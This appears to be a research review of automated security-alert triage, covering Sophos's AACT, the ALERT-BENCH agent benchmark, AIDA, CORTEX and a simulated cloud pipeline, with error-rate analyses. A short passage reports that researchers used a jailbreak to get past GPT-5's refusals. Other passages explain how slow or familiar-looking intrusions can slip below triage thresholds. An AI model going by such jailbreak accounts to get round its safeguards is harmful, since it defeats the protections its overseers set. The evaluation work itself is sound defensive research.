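Sophos samples each category equally, however many alerts the category produces. Analysts therefore see some alerts from rare categories, but the share of errors in the sample differs from the share among all closed alerts.

Suppose AACT closes 99,000 alerts in a common category, 0.2% of them wrongly, and 1,000 in a rare category, 5% of them wrongly. The overall error rate is about 0.25%. A sample of 500 alerts from each category would contain about 26 errors in 1,000 alerts, or 2.6%. Weighting each category by its size would correct this, but Turcotte and colleagues do not mention doing so. Without weighting, the published rate could be too high, as in this example, or too low if the common categories have higher error rates.

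The analysts who review the sample can also make mistakes. If they overlook the same share of attacks in the sample as among the alerts that AACT passes on, the measured false-negative rate stays the same. But they may well do worse on the sample, because AACT closes the alerts that most resemble ones analysts have dismissed before. If they recognised 90% of the attacks among the alerts passed on but only half of those in the sample, and the measured rate was 1.36%, the true rate would be about 2.4%.

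AACT normally displays its score beside the alert with the main reasons for it, and Turcotte and colleagues do not mention hiding the score from the reviewers of sampled alerts. Bono's trial suggests that reviewers who see the score would overlook more errors.

### From a rate to missed alerts and missed attacks

If 1.36% is a true false-negative rate, the expected number of missed alerts is:

Missed alerts = all alerts × share that are attack-related × 0.0136

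For the SOC in the earlier example, with 10,000 alerts of which 0.2% relate to attacks, this gives 0.27 wrongly closed alerts, or about one in every 37,000. In Sophos's dataset, analysts investigated about 13.5% of all alerts. At that share, 1,350 of the 10,000 alerts would matter, and AACT would wrongly close about 18.

The first estimate is less reliable than the second. AACT's main inputs are past investigation rates. In a SOC where analysts investigate only one alert in 500, those rates are near zero for almost every category. Categories that contain attacks would be harder to tell from the rest, so the false-negative rate could be much higher than at Sophos.

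AACT missed fewer attacks than alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts also produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Two is probably a minimum, since Sophos might never learn of an attack if AACT closed its only alert and that alert was not in the sample.

### Results on simulated attacks

An open dataset allows a test that does not depend on analysts being right. The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) staged attacks on eight simulated networks and published 2,655,821 alerts from them, with labels showing which ones the attacks had caused. Turcotte and colleagues ran these alerts through AACT in time order, as if an analyst had correctly labelled each one one to 16 minutes after it appeared.

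The Sophos researchers compared AACT with DeepCase, an earlier system that groups similar sequences of alerts so that people can label a whole group at once. They also tried a simple baseline that used only how often alerts in the same category had been malicious.

| Method | Alerts removed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| AACT | 95.45% | 9.03% |
| Category history alone | 95.45% | 12.44% |
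| DeepCase | 89.74% | 33.03% |

AACT's rate is much higher here than in live use, partly because this test used a threshold of 0.5. The small gap between AACT and the baseline is more informative, because it means that most of AACT's success on this dataset could come from looking up how earlier alerts of the same kind had turned out. The simulated analysts were always right, so the test leaves out the errors that real analysts would pass on.

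The comparison puts DeepCase at a disadvantage because the researchers counted the malicious alerts it didn't score as missed. DeepCase left an average of 8,558 alerts per test unscored, about three-quarters of them malicious. Among the alerts it scored, it recognised 93.2% of the malicious ones, while AACT recognised 91% of all malicious alerts. A working SOC could send unscored alerts to a person, as Foresite does when its agent returns "unknown".

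A later experiment on the same data shows how badly triage can perform without a history of decisions. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that judged alerts from their signatures (the patterns that triggered them) and rough counts. The researchers grouped alerts by machine, signature and five-minute period, and allowed for review of about a quarter of the groups. The model kept only 6.0% of the attack-related groups, whereas ranking the groups by alert count kept 42.4%. Random selection would have kept about 25%.

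### Expert judgement or a record of past decisions

The main argument for a system like AACT is that it applies expert judgement to more alerts than experts could read. Sophos's experts told the researchers that analysts consider how colleagues handled similar alerts and how unusual an alert is for the customer. AACT can check both for every alert in about three seconds, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Turcotte and colleagues also argue that analysts mislabel more alerts as their workload grows, so removing harmless alerts should improve decisions on the rest.

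But AACT reproduces the analysts' decisions without most of the evidence the analysts used. The inputs described in 2025 do not include the command a program ran or the contents of a file. Suppose two alerts belong to the same category and involve entities with the same history, but one comes from an administrator's script and the other from an intruder. AACT would give them nearly the same score, while an expert who opened both might see the difference immediately.

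AACT also inherits analysts' mistakes. Sophos knows of two attacks that AACT missed, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Customers report most such errors, according to Turcotte and colleagues, so the labels are usually correct by the time Sophos retrains the model. However, the investigation rates come from recent decisions, including wrong ones that nobody has corrected yet. Labels can also stay wrong if customers don't notice the mistake.

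Many of the early alerts in the 3CX attack were dismissed. If those dismissals had fed into AACT, they would have lowered its rates for that kind of alert across all customers while the malware was spreading. But AACT updates its counts within five minutes, so if a few analysts had recognised the attack, similar alerts at every other customer would soon have scored higher.

Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. This should reduce isolated errors, but it would not have helped with 3CX, where many people made the same mistake. Experts also sometimes disagree about what deserves attention. *REFINE* (2026), a study of how triage criteria change, cites interview research that found disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts.

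New kinds of attack are another problem for AACT, because it sets the investigation rate to zero when a customer has never had alerts in a category. It gives the same value to a category that analysts always dismiss. Other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, can still show that the alert is new, and the rates from other customers may help. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more principled to start from an estimate based on prior expectations. They do not report a separate false-negative rate for new categories, so it is unclear how much worse AACT does on them.

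Such alerts are common in some SOCs. *SherAgent* described one where more than half of the sampled alerts were first-time occurrences, and AACT would have had little history to use there.

A new attack can also set off a familiar alert, which may be more dangerous because analysts' past decisions then favor closing it. The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" alerts, for example, came from a rule that had raised false alarms before. Turcotte and colleagues consider deliberate evasion a low risk because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough to mislead the analysts. That is true of an attacker who wants to change AACT's scores, but an intruder whose activity falls into a category that analysts already dismiss has no need to change them.

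### Changes over time and differences between customers

AACT's short time windows let its scores follow changes in what analysts investigate. The researchers also kept the names of particular machines and users out of the model. A laptop may be involved in an attack one month and set off only harmless alerts the next, so a model that relied on the laptop's name would need frequent retraining, although retraining takes only about 26 minutes. In their tests on past alerts, the researchers always trained the model on older alerts and tested it on newer ones, so information about later attacks could not improve its results.

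Sophos also excludes from AACT's training data the alerts that AACT closed. Otherwise the model would be trained on its own decisions as if they were known to be correct. The sampled alerts partly fill the gap, since each is labeled with a person's decision.

Once AACT closes nearly every alert in a category, that sample becomes almost the only source of new analyst decisions about it. If AACT closed 50 alerts a week in a category and Sophos sampled one in 100, analysts would see one every two weeks. There would usually be no recent decisions from which to calculate the one-day and seven-day rates, and AACT could keep closing alerts for some time after the category had become dangerous. Sophos has not published how many alerts it samples, so it is unclear whether this is a problem in practice.

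To account for differences between customers, AACT combines each customer's own rates with the rates for all customers, and the customer's own rates had more influence on its predictions. AACT can therefore close an alert about a routine scan at one company and pass on the same alert at another where nobody runs scans. But the 1.36% false-negative rate is an average over all customers, and a company with unusual systems or very few past alerts could have a much higher one.

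### What Sophos runs now, and how much of it concerns the cloud

AACT appears to be the model behind Threat Score, a 0-to-10 rating that the security company Secureworks launched in February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Sophos has since bought Secureworks. Secureworks' *Threat Score* describes the same kinds of input and specifies that the model assesses only high and critical alerts. For lower-severity alerts, the rating repeats the original severity.

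Sophos's *A needle in a stack of needles*, an account of Labrèche's 2026 talk, follows two weeks of records from the company's customers through each stage of filtering and shows how few alerts remain.

| What the software does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Searches 11.8 trillion events for signs of attack | About 2.6 billion alerts |
| Groups duplicates and related alerts | 251.4 million |
| Applies suppression rules | 211 million |
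| Sets aside medium and lower severities | 138,917 |
| Closes alerts that the model scores as unlikely threats | 81,573 |

The model closed 57,344 alerts, or 41% of those it scored, but it scored only about one in 1,500 of the alerts that remained after suppression. If the 2025 measurement had the same severity limit, the 1.36% excludes any attack whose alerts were all medium or lower, as well as any that a suppression rule hid. The severity limit and suppression rules keep far more alerts from analysts than the model does.

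Analysts can still use the lower-severity alerts as context. In the case Labrèche presented, two high-scoring alerts about possible password theft led analysts to lower-severity malware alerts on the same machine. Together, the alerts revealed an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. Sophos accepts a few false negatives because most attacks produce several alerts. But if the model had closed the two password alerts, analysts might never have looked at the others.

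In February, Secureworks (2026) also added threat intelligence from two outside services, VirusTotal and APIVoid, to the model's score. This should help the model recognise known malicious files and addresses that analysts have not dealt with before. It would help less with a new supply-chain attack, since a clean VirusTotal result reassured 3CX.

It is unclear how much of this evidence concerns the cloud. Turcotte and colleagues do not break down their alerts by source. Help Net Security's *Secureworks Threat Score reduces alert noise and time to respond* lists alerts from the cloud, computers, networks, email, identity systems and business applications among the training data, but does not give each source's share. The AIT alerts came from conventional system and network logs. The 1.36% is therefore only indirect evidence of how safely such a model would close alerts from a service like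 GuardDuty.

Sophos now also uses AI agents for triage and investigation. In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor writes that the triage agent removes duplicates, recognises authorised security tests and assigns each case a severity that determines whether an analyst needs to review it. Hovor reports that this cuts alert noise by more than 60%, and lists wider cloud coverage as a planned addition.

In May, Sophos (2026) reported that AI had closed 52% of its MDR cases without human intervention, in a service with 40,000 customers. In July, Sophos (2026) repeated the figure and said that analysts set the limits within which the AI acts. The 52% is a share of cases rather than alerts, and may include real threats that the AI dealt with correctly, so it cannot be compared with AACT's 61%.

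Neither announcement gives a false-negative rate. In *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, Montenegro (2026) asks how often the AI acts to contain something harmless, which Sophos has not reported either. The 1.36% cannot substitute for the missing false-negative rate, because the agents make different decisions from different evidence. But Sophos could measure the agents in much the same way, by sending a sample of the cases they would have closed to analysts who cannot see the AI's verdict.

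## ALERT-BENCH: why language-model agents dismissed real attacks

Unlike AACT, the AI agents that Microsoft, Google and Sophos now sell use a language model to gather evidence about each alert and then judge it. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues, from two American universities and Google, published ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well such agents investigate. Agents built to five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack-related alerts. The researchers used transcripts of every investigation to see where the agents went wrong, and applied what they learned to build a system, AIDA, that missed 3.1%.

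### How the test worked

The alerts come from one of the eight simulated networks that the Austrian Institute of Technology attacked, the same collection Sophos used to test AACT. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of that network's logs into Wazuh, an open-source program for collecting and searching logs. They then sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack.

An agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, follow a user or internet address through the logs, count events, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It must then dismiss the alert or escalate it, and explain why. All five approaches used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The counts in the table follow from the rates and totals that Tsegai and colleagues published.

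| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
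| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and used the fewest tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and did worst. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* reports a similar result for newer models on a log-analysis task, where more reasoning effort often raised the cost without improving the score. The models in that task had to judge whether a set of logs was synthetic. The logs were synthetic, so a model inclined to suspect fakes would have scored well.

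Even Direct-Prompt would make a poor filter. If analysts recognised 85–90% of the attack-related alerts it passed on, the filter and analysts together would miss 46–49% of all attack-related alerts, compared with 35–39% for the rough human baseline.

However, the agents could have found most of the evidence. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches. A team that read every alert that any approach escalated would miss only 26 attack alerts (11.6%), but would also have to read 143 false alarms.

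### Empty searches treated as evidence of innocence

ReAct's searches found nothing for 70 of the attack alerts, and it dismissed 69 of those (98.6%). When at least one search found something, it dismissed 47 of 155 (30.3%). Direct-Prompt also dismissed 47 attack alerts after finding something, so the whole difference in dismissed attack alerts between the two approaches comes from cases where the searches found nothing.

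An empty result means only that one search matched no records. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or name, or the relevant activity may never have reached the logs. Searching longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, agents that had found nothing dismissed 937 alerts correctly and 211 wrongly. Their error rate was about 18%, twice the rate for dismissals where the agent had found something.

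The empty searches may not have caused all of these mistakes, because an isolated event leaves few records to find and may also be harder to judge. Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a control. The dismissal rate for those alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between searches that found something and searches that didn't. But the agents dismissed about 97% of benign alerts overall, so the rate had little room to rise.

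Agents outside security have the same problem. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a study of how agents react when a search tool refuses to answer, reports that tool failures are usually silent and that agents treat an empty response as data. *GroundEval* (2026) includes a test for this weakness. In one example, the agent must determine whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident, and a correct "no" counts only if the agent looked where the review should have been. A similar test for triage would accept a dismissal only if the agent had searched the logs where the attack would have appeared.

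Checking only that the agent searched is a weaker test. In its own tests of security agents, Elastic caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 if it lacks the tool calls it needed. This penalises an agent that invents a result, but an agent that searches the wrong hour and finds nothing has still made a tool call.

### Self-review that broke correct decisions

Self-Refine changed its decisions on 95 alerts during its review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

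Most of Self-Refine's changes reversed correct dismissals, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, but its net loss was only six attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification had caught 121 attack alerts before its review and kept only 67. A team with time to read more alerts could tolerate the extra false alarms, but dismissing correctly flagged alerts could hide an attack.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui that may explain this, which found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output yet correct identical errors presented as someone else's. Having a separate session review the decision might therefore help, but it would not necessarily remove errors that come from the model itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) accordingly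 distinguishes a reviewer with a fresh context from one that uses a different model.

### No extra investigation before closing

An agent should investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, because a closed alert may get no further review. None of the five approaches required this. Agents ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation.

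Counting only searches that found something makes the comparison worse. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Self-Consistency, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification also had less evidence when they dismissed alerts than when they escalated them, but Direct-Prompt showed no difference. Google's triage agent has a related weakness, since it stops early on alerts it rates as low risk.

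### How AIDA reaches a decision

AIDA stands for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis. It divides the work among four components, three of which use a language model:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and retries temporary failures. It records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run. Later steps can add to this record but cannot overwrite it.
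3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for something specific that is missing and could change it.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or asks for another round, and after three rounds it must decide.

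AIDA requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The Judge can escalate when there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs an innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Its instructions say that finding no other suspicious events is not enough by itself.

Tsegai and colleagues give the example of an alert about a successful email login. The Strategist found seven successful logins to one account in three minutes, all from the same internal address, and concluded with 95% confidence that it was an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside connections, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

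An intruder using a stolen password on a compromised office machine could have left much the same records. The Judge's instructions also allow it to dismiss an alert that shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. The stricter standard is therefore likely to protect best against attacks that leave visible traces. It would help less with an intrusion like the one at the State Department, where the access looked authorised.

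### What AIDA caught, and what it would send to people

The table compares AIDA with Direct-Prompt, the best of the simple approaches, on the same 1,247 alerts.

| | Direct-Prompt: closed | Direct-Prompt: passed to a person | AIDA: closed | AIDA: passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,021 | 1 | 1,010 | 12 |
| Attack-related | 91 | 134 | 7 | 218 |
| Total | 1,112 | 135 | 1,017 | 230 |

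With AIDA, closure reliability rises from 91.8% to 99.3% and the false-negative rate falls from 40.4% to 3.1%. AIDA sends people 18.4% of the alerts instead of 10.8%, and 84 of the 95 additional alerts relate to the attack. Even perfect triage would have to send 18.0%, the share of the sample that is attack-related.

In most SOCs, attacks are much rarer. If both systems kept the same error rates on the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 20 of them attack-related, the results would be roughly these:

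| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts missed, of 20 | 8 | fewer than 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 117 |
| Closure reliability | 99.92% | 99.99% |

Closure reliability is again nearly the same for both. AIDA's precision would drop from 95% to about 14%, and reading every alert it passed on would take around 23 hours at ten minutes each. A team that could handle only ten false alarms a day would also need a way to rank the alerts.

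AIDA with GPT-4.1 also costs about $1,090 per 10,000 alerts, compared with about $160 for the cheapest approach.

Empty searches were much rarer with AIDA but still a problem. AIDA found at least some records before every verdict on an attack alert, and only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search. It missed four of those ten attacks, compared with three of the other 215.

### Which part of AIDA made the difference

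AIDA's most distinctive feature, the separation of investigator, challenger and judge, caught no additional attacks in the main test. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist would have escalated. Without those corrections, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12 and missed the same seven attack alerts. The Judge never requested a second round, so the test did not show whether requesting more evidence helps GPT-4.1.

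Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The published rates imply these counts:

| Version | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

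The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The differences in missed alerts are too small to rank the versions, but they suggest that most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt came from how the Strategist investigates. The clearest benefit of a separate Judge was fewer false alarms.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of this. They say that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that the Strategist should try different searches if the first ones find little. They also say that, for scanning, the alert text may be the only evidence. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would be an easy way to test how much the wording matters.

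The stricter standard for dismissal led AIDA to search more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27). For searches that found something, the averages were 2.78 and 1.93. An organisation could probably adopt this standard without building the rest of AIDA.

### How far the results can be generalised

The sample contains little variety. Two Wazuh rules for web requests that the server rejected produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would miss five attack alerts and raise no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA.

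Nobody could safely choose such a filter without seeing the labels, because broken links and faulty programs cause the same errors on other networks. But it would work here, which means ALERT-BENCH mainly tests whether an agent recognises web scanning. The sample has only two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them. It also missed all three alerts about service scanning.

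Some of the errors were probably unavoidable. AIDA missed all three attack alerts whose log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

All 225 attack alerts also come from one four-day campaign, which is too narrow a test to estimate how many separate attacks such agents would miss. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of the alerts, so in a real SOC the attack would have reached an analyst under every approach. An analyst might also close a single rejected web request, since public websites receive them constantly.

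Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying the agents' mistakes on these 1,247 alerts, then tested it on the same alerts. They used 170 separate alerts to adjust the instructions, but those came from the same network and four days. The 3.1% is therefore a favourable estimate.

A second simulated network, where attackers also cracked passwords, ran commands remotely and stole data, offers a better check. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised false alarms on two of 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but there were so few attack alerts that the true false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The researchers report no results for the five simple approaches on this network, so the size of AIDA's advantage there is unknown.

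The one missed alert concerned a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The Strategist searched for that address, found only the original alert, and classified it as harmless. The Adversary and the Judge agreed, but their review was of little use because they relied on the Strategist's searches and had the same incomplete evidence.

AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen3.5 9B each missed four attack alerts and raised one false alarm. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only five attacks. An organisation that switches models would therefore need to measure the false-negative rate again.

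The alerts concern web servers, email logins and network traffic, and none came from a cloud service such as GuardDuty. The agents could not look up staff roles or approved maintenance. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding search tools for such information.

### Newer models, with and without the evidence in hand

Newer models have done much better on a test that doesn't require them to work out which logs to search. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March as part of SIABench. This triage test has 135 network alerts, each supplied with a recording of the relevant traffic, cut into segments of about 10,000 packets. The agent still has to analyse the recording. The table combines the results from the test's two sources of alerts.

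| Model | Attack alerts missed, of 55 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 missed 5.5% of the attack alerts, but with only 55 of them, its true false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, missed 14.5% here, while GPT-4.1, which is newer and more capable, missed 40.4% with Direct-Prompt. Having the right evidence may matter more than having a newer model. But the two tests use different attacks, and GPT-4o-mini missed fewer partly because it called so many harmless alerts attacks.

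The same models struggled with longer investigations. SIABench also includes 25 incidents, each with several questions about what the attacker did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly for eight incidents, and GPT-5 did so for five. One mistake often led to others. For instance, when a model failed to extract a malicious file, it could not answer any questions about that file.

In April, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents an even less guided task, finding signs of an attack in a database of raw Windows logs. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, none of the 11 leading models tested met the passing standard of finding more than half of the evidence for every type of attacker tactic. A model could fail because of a single tactic, and models released since April may do better. Still, the result fits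 the pattern in ALERT-BENCH, where agents did worst when their searches found nothing.

Models can still miss attacks when they are given the evidence behind an alert. *SecAlertBench* contains 8,322 alerts from the SOCs of three large companies, with details such as the contents of web requests and the server's replies. The 16 models tested missed 20.3% of attack alerts on average and wrongly flagged 44.1% of the others. At those rates, the SOC with 10,000 alerts would miss four of the 20 that matter and have about 4,400 false alarms to read. The Gemini models that erased 31–44% of attack cases in Canale's simulation had also received events behind each alert.

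Some newer models may also refuse to investigate. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules, to get GPT-5 to complete every scenario. Cisco Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of its comparison because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts. A triage system should treat a refusal like any other missing verdict and pass the alert to a person.

### CORTEX and the alerts it would miss

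*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) covers cloud alerts more directly. It describes a system, also called CORTEX, in which a group of agents share the work of triage. Several of the paper's authors work for the security company Fluency Security. They tested the system on investigations from working SOCs, including changes to AWS permissions and logins to Microsoft's cloud services. One agent matches each alert to one or more workflows, others gather the evidence those workflows require, and a final agent combines the results. If any workflow calls for escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

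The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2% but no false-negative rate. Its definition is ambiguous, so the 14.2% could be either the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX escalated or the share of closed alerts that needed action.

The missing rate can be estimated from two other results. CORTEX had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.78 on alerts that needed action and 0.86 on those that did not. If *E* is the total number of errors, then:

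- F1 for alerts needing action = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*) = 0.78, so *TP* ≈ 1.77*E*
- F1 for other alerts = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *E*) = 0.86, so *TN* ≈ 3.07*E*

Under either reading of the 14.2%, about half of the errors are missed alerts. CORTEX therefore missed about 22% of the alerts that needed action, and its closure reliability was about 86%. The same calculation gives 31–36% missed for a single agent with the same tools, so dividing the work seems to have helped.

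Some of CORTEX's published instructions could cause such misses. When a guest account does something unusual, an agent looks up the account's record and escalates only if the guest is an administrator. If it finds no record, it marks the guest's status as "Unknown", and the workflow does not escalate. The agents in ALERT-BENCH made a similar mistake when they treated empty searches as a reason to dismiss alerts, but CORTEX's designers wrote it into the instructions. CORTEX's workflow for changes to login methods does escalate when it cannot find the account.

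Another workflow escalates malicious PowerShell commands (typed or scripted instructions on a Windows machine) only when the user is an administrator. An intruder who started with an ordinary employee's account could run these commands without triggering an escalation, and CORTEX would close the alert unless another workflow applied. A team can find gaps like these before deploying a triage system by checking what each rule does when a lookup finds nothing or the user has no special privileges.

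## A simulated cloud-scale pipeline: what the model removes and what a fixed policy saves

ALERT-BENCH and CORTEX score triage one alert at a time, so neither measures how many whole attacks an organisation would miss. In November 2026, Canale measured this by following simulated attacks from the logs to the analysts' queue. When a language model judged every alert, it removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then built a pipeline in which a fixed policy limits which alerts the model may close, and the model removed far fewer attacks.

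### The simulated company

The company is modelled on Google's published infrastructure. It has 200 employees with 343 laptops and other devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources cover staff devices, sign-ins, administrators' work, the software that schedules programs, stored data and running containers.

Canale added 26 types of attack. Eighteen leave traces in only one layer of the system, for example when a container unexpectedly opens a command shell. The other eight leave traces in several layers. In one, someone takes emergency access when there is no emergency and then opens sessions on user data, which leaves evidence in the administrators' log, the control system and the containers.

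The simulation also contains harmless work that looks like an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage, or backups copying large amounts of data at night. Because every event has a label, Canale can count an attack even when triage closes its only alert, a case Sophos might never learn of.

The pipeline has three stages:

1. Detection: rules and learned baselines turn log events into signals, most of them too weak to justify an alert.
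2. Combination: software adds up the signals about an account, device or service and raises an alert when the total risk is high enough.
3. Triage: a language model reads the alert and decides whether an analyst should see it.

In the simulation Canale used to test the model, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts. Canale scores each version of the pipeline by the share of attacks it finds while raising at most ten false alarms a day.

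### How three weak signals become an alert

The combination software keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each account, device or service. When a signal with weight *w* arrives, the software updates the score:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If *r* and *w* were the chances that the earlier evidence and the new signal each point to an attack, and the two were independent, (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*) would be the chance that neither does. Canale cautions that the scores are not probabilities, so they are better for ranking alerts than for estimating how likely an attack is.

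Suppose three signals, each with a weight of 0.4, arrive within a few minutes for an account that starts with no risk.

| Signal | Calculation | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in at an unusual hour | 1 − 1 × 0.6 | 0.40 |
| First use of a device | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Unusually large read of stored data | 1 − 0.36 × 0.6 | 0.78 |

The software raises an alert once the risk reaches 0.7, as long as two different rules contributed or one signal weighs at least 0.5. No signal in the example would have been enough alone.

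The weight depends on how often a rule fires. If a signal has a score *s* and its rule fires *f* times a day, then:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.8 therefore weighs 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, but only 0.04 if the rule fires 190 times. Three signals weighing 0.04 each would bring the risk to 0.12. This formula produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount for frequent rules, and both found the same 62% of attacks.

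The discount can also hide an attack, much as a suppression rule does, even if nobody has written a rule. A program that nobody in the company has run before is normally a useful warning sign. But when employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the warning became routine and lost most of its weight. The detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

Risk also halves every six hours. If the three signals in the table arrived six hours apart, the risk after the third would be only 0.56. Further signals at the same interval would never push it above 0.57, so a patient intruder could stay below the threshold indefinitely. A longer half-life would catch some slow attacks, but it would also let more risk build up from harmless events. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 a day to 120.

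Canale tested the method on deliberately faint attacks, each made of three slight anomalies a few hours apart involving the same person or service. Fixed patterns applied to one event at a time detected 25% of these attacks, and the combined signals detected 70%.

This is a strong argument against discarding low-severity alerts before software has combined them. An alert that deserves no attention by itself may add the last bit of risk needed to reveal an attack. Canale removed whole groups of logs rather than removing signals by severity. Without the records from running machines and containers, the share of attacks found fell from 72% to 28%.

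### What links between accounts and services add

An intruder who moves from an account to a service may leave one weak signal on each, so that neither total reaches the threshold. Canale's software therefore records which accounts, devices, services and data appear together in events. A signal about one of them adds 40% of its weight to the totals of those directly linked to it. Anything with more than 150 links passes nothing on, because a popular shared service would otherwise spread suspicion to everyone who uses it.

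Suppose an engineer's account changes a job, and the job then reads a dataset. The account, the job and the dataset each have one signal with a weight of 0.6. A linked signal contributes 0.24.

| | Risk without links | Risk with links |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.70 (0.696 before rounding) |
| Job | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.77 |
| Dataset | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.70 (0.696 before rounding) |

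Without links there is no alert. With them, the job crosses the threshold, while the account and the dataset fall just short.

Canale measured the effect of the links by removing them while keeping the attacks and signals the same. The links raised the share found within the budget from 62% to 81% among the 121 attacks that crossed layers, but only from 63% to 66% among the 238 single-layer attacks. They therefore helped most with the attacks that an analyst reading one log would be least likely to see in full. Amazon's correlation feature also combines weak signals, though Canale did not test it.

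The links depend on accurate records of who owns which device and which service runs which job. Without the device inventory, the software treated an employee and their laptop as unrelated. The same activity could then trigger a separate alert for each, and false alarms rose by 64%.

### What the model removed when it judged every alert

Canale first gave the model alerts from the version without links. Each alert came with up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as the person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. The model labelled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence score. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

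The test covered a day and a half and included 73 attacks, 39 of which the earlier stages had detected. The table shows how many of those 39 were left with no alert under each of two Google models, the small, fast Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Attack cases lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 (44%) |
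| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 (31%) |

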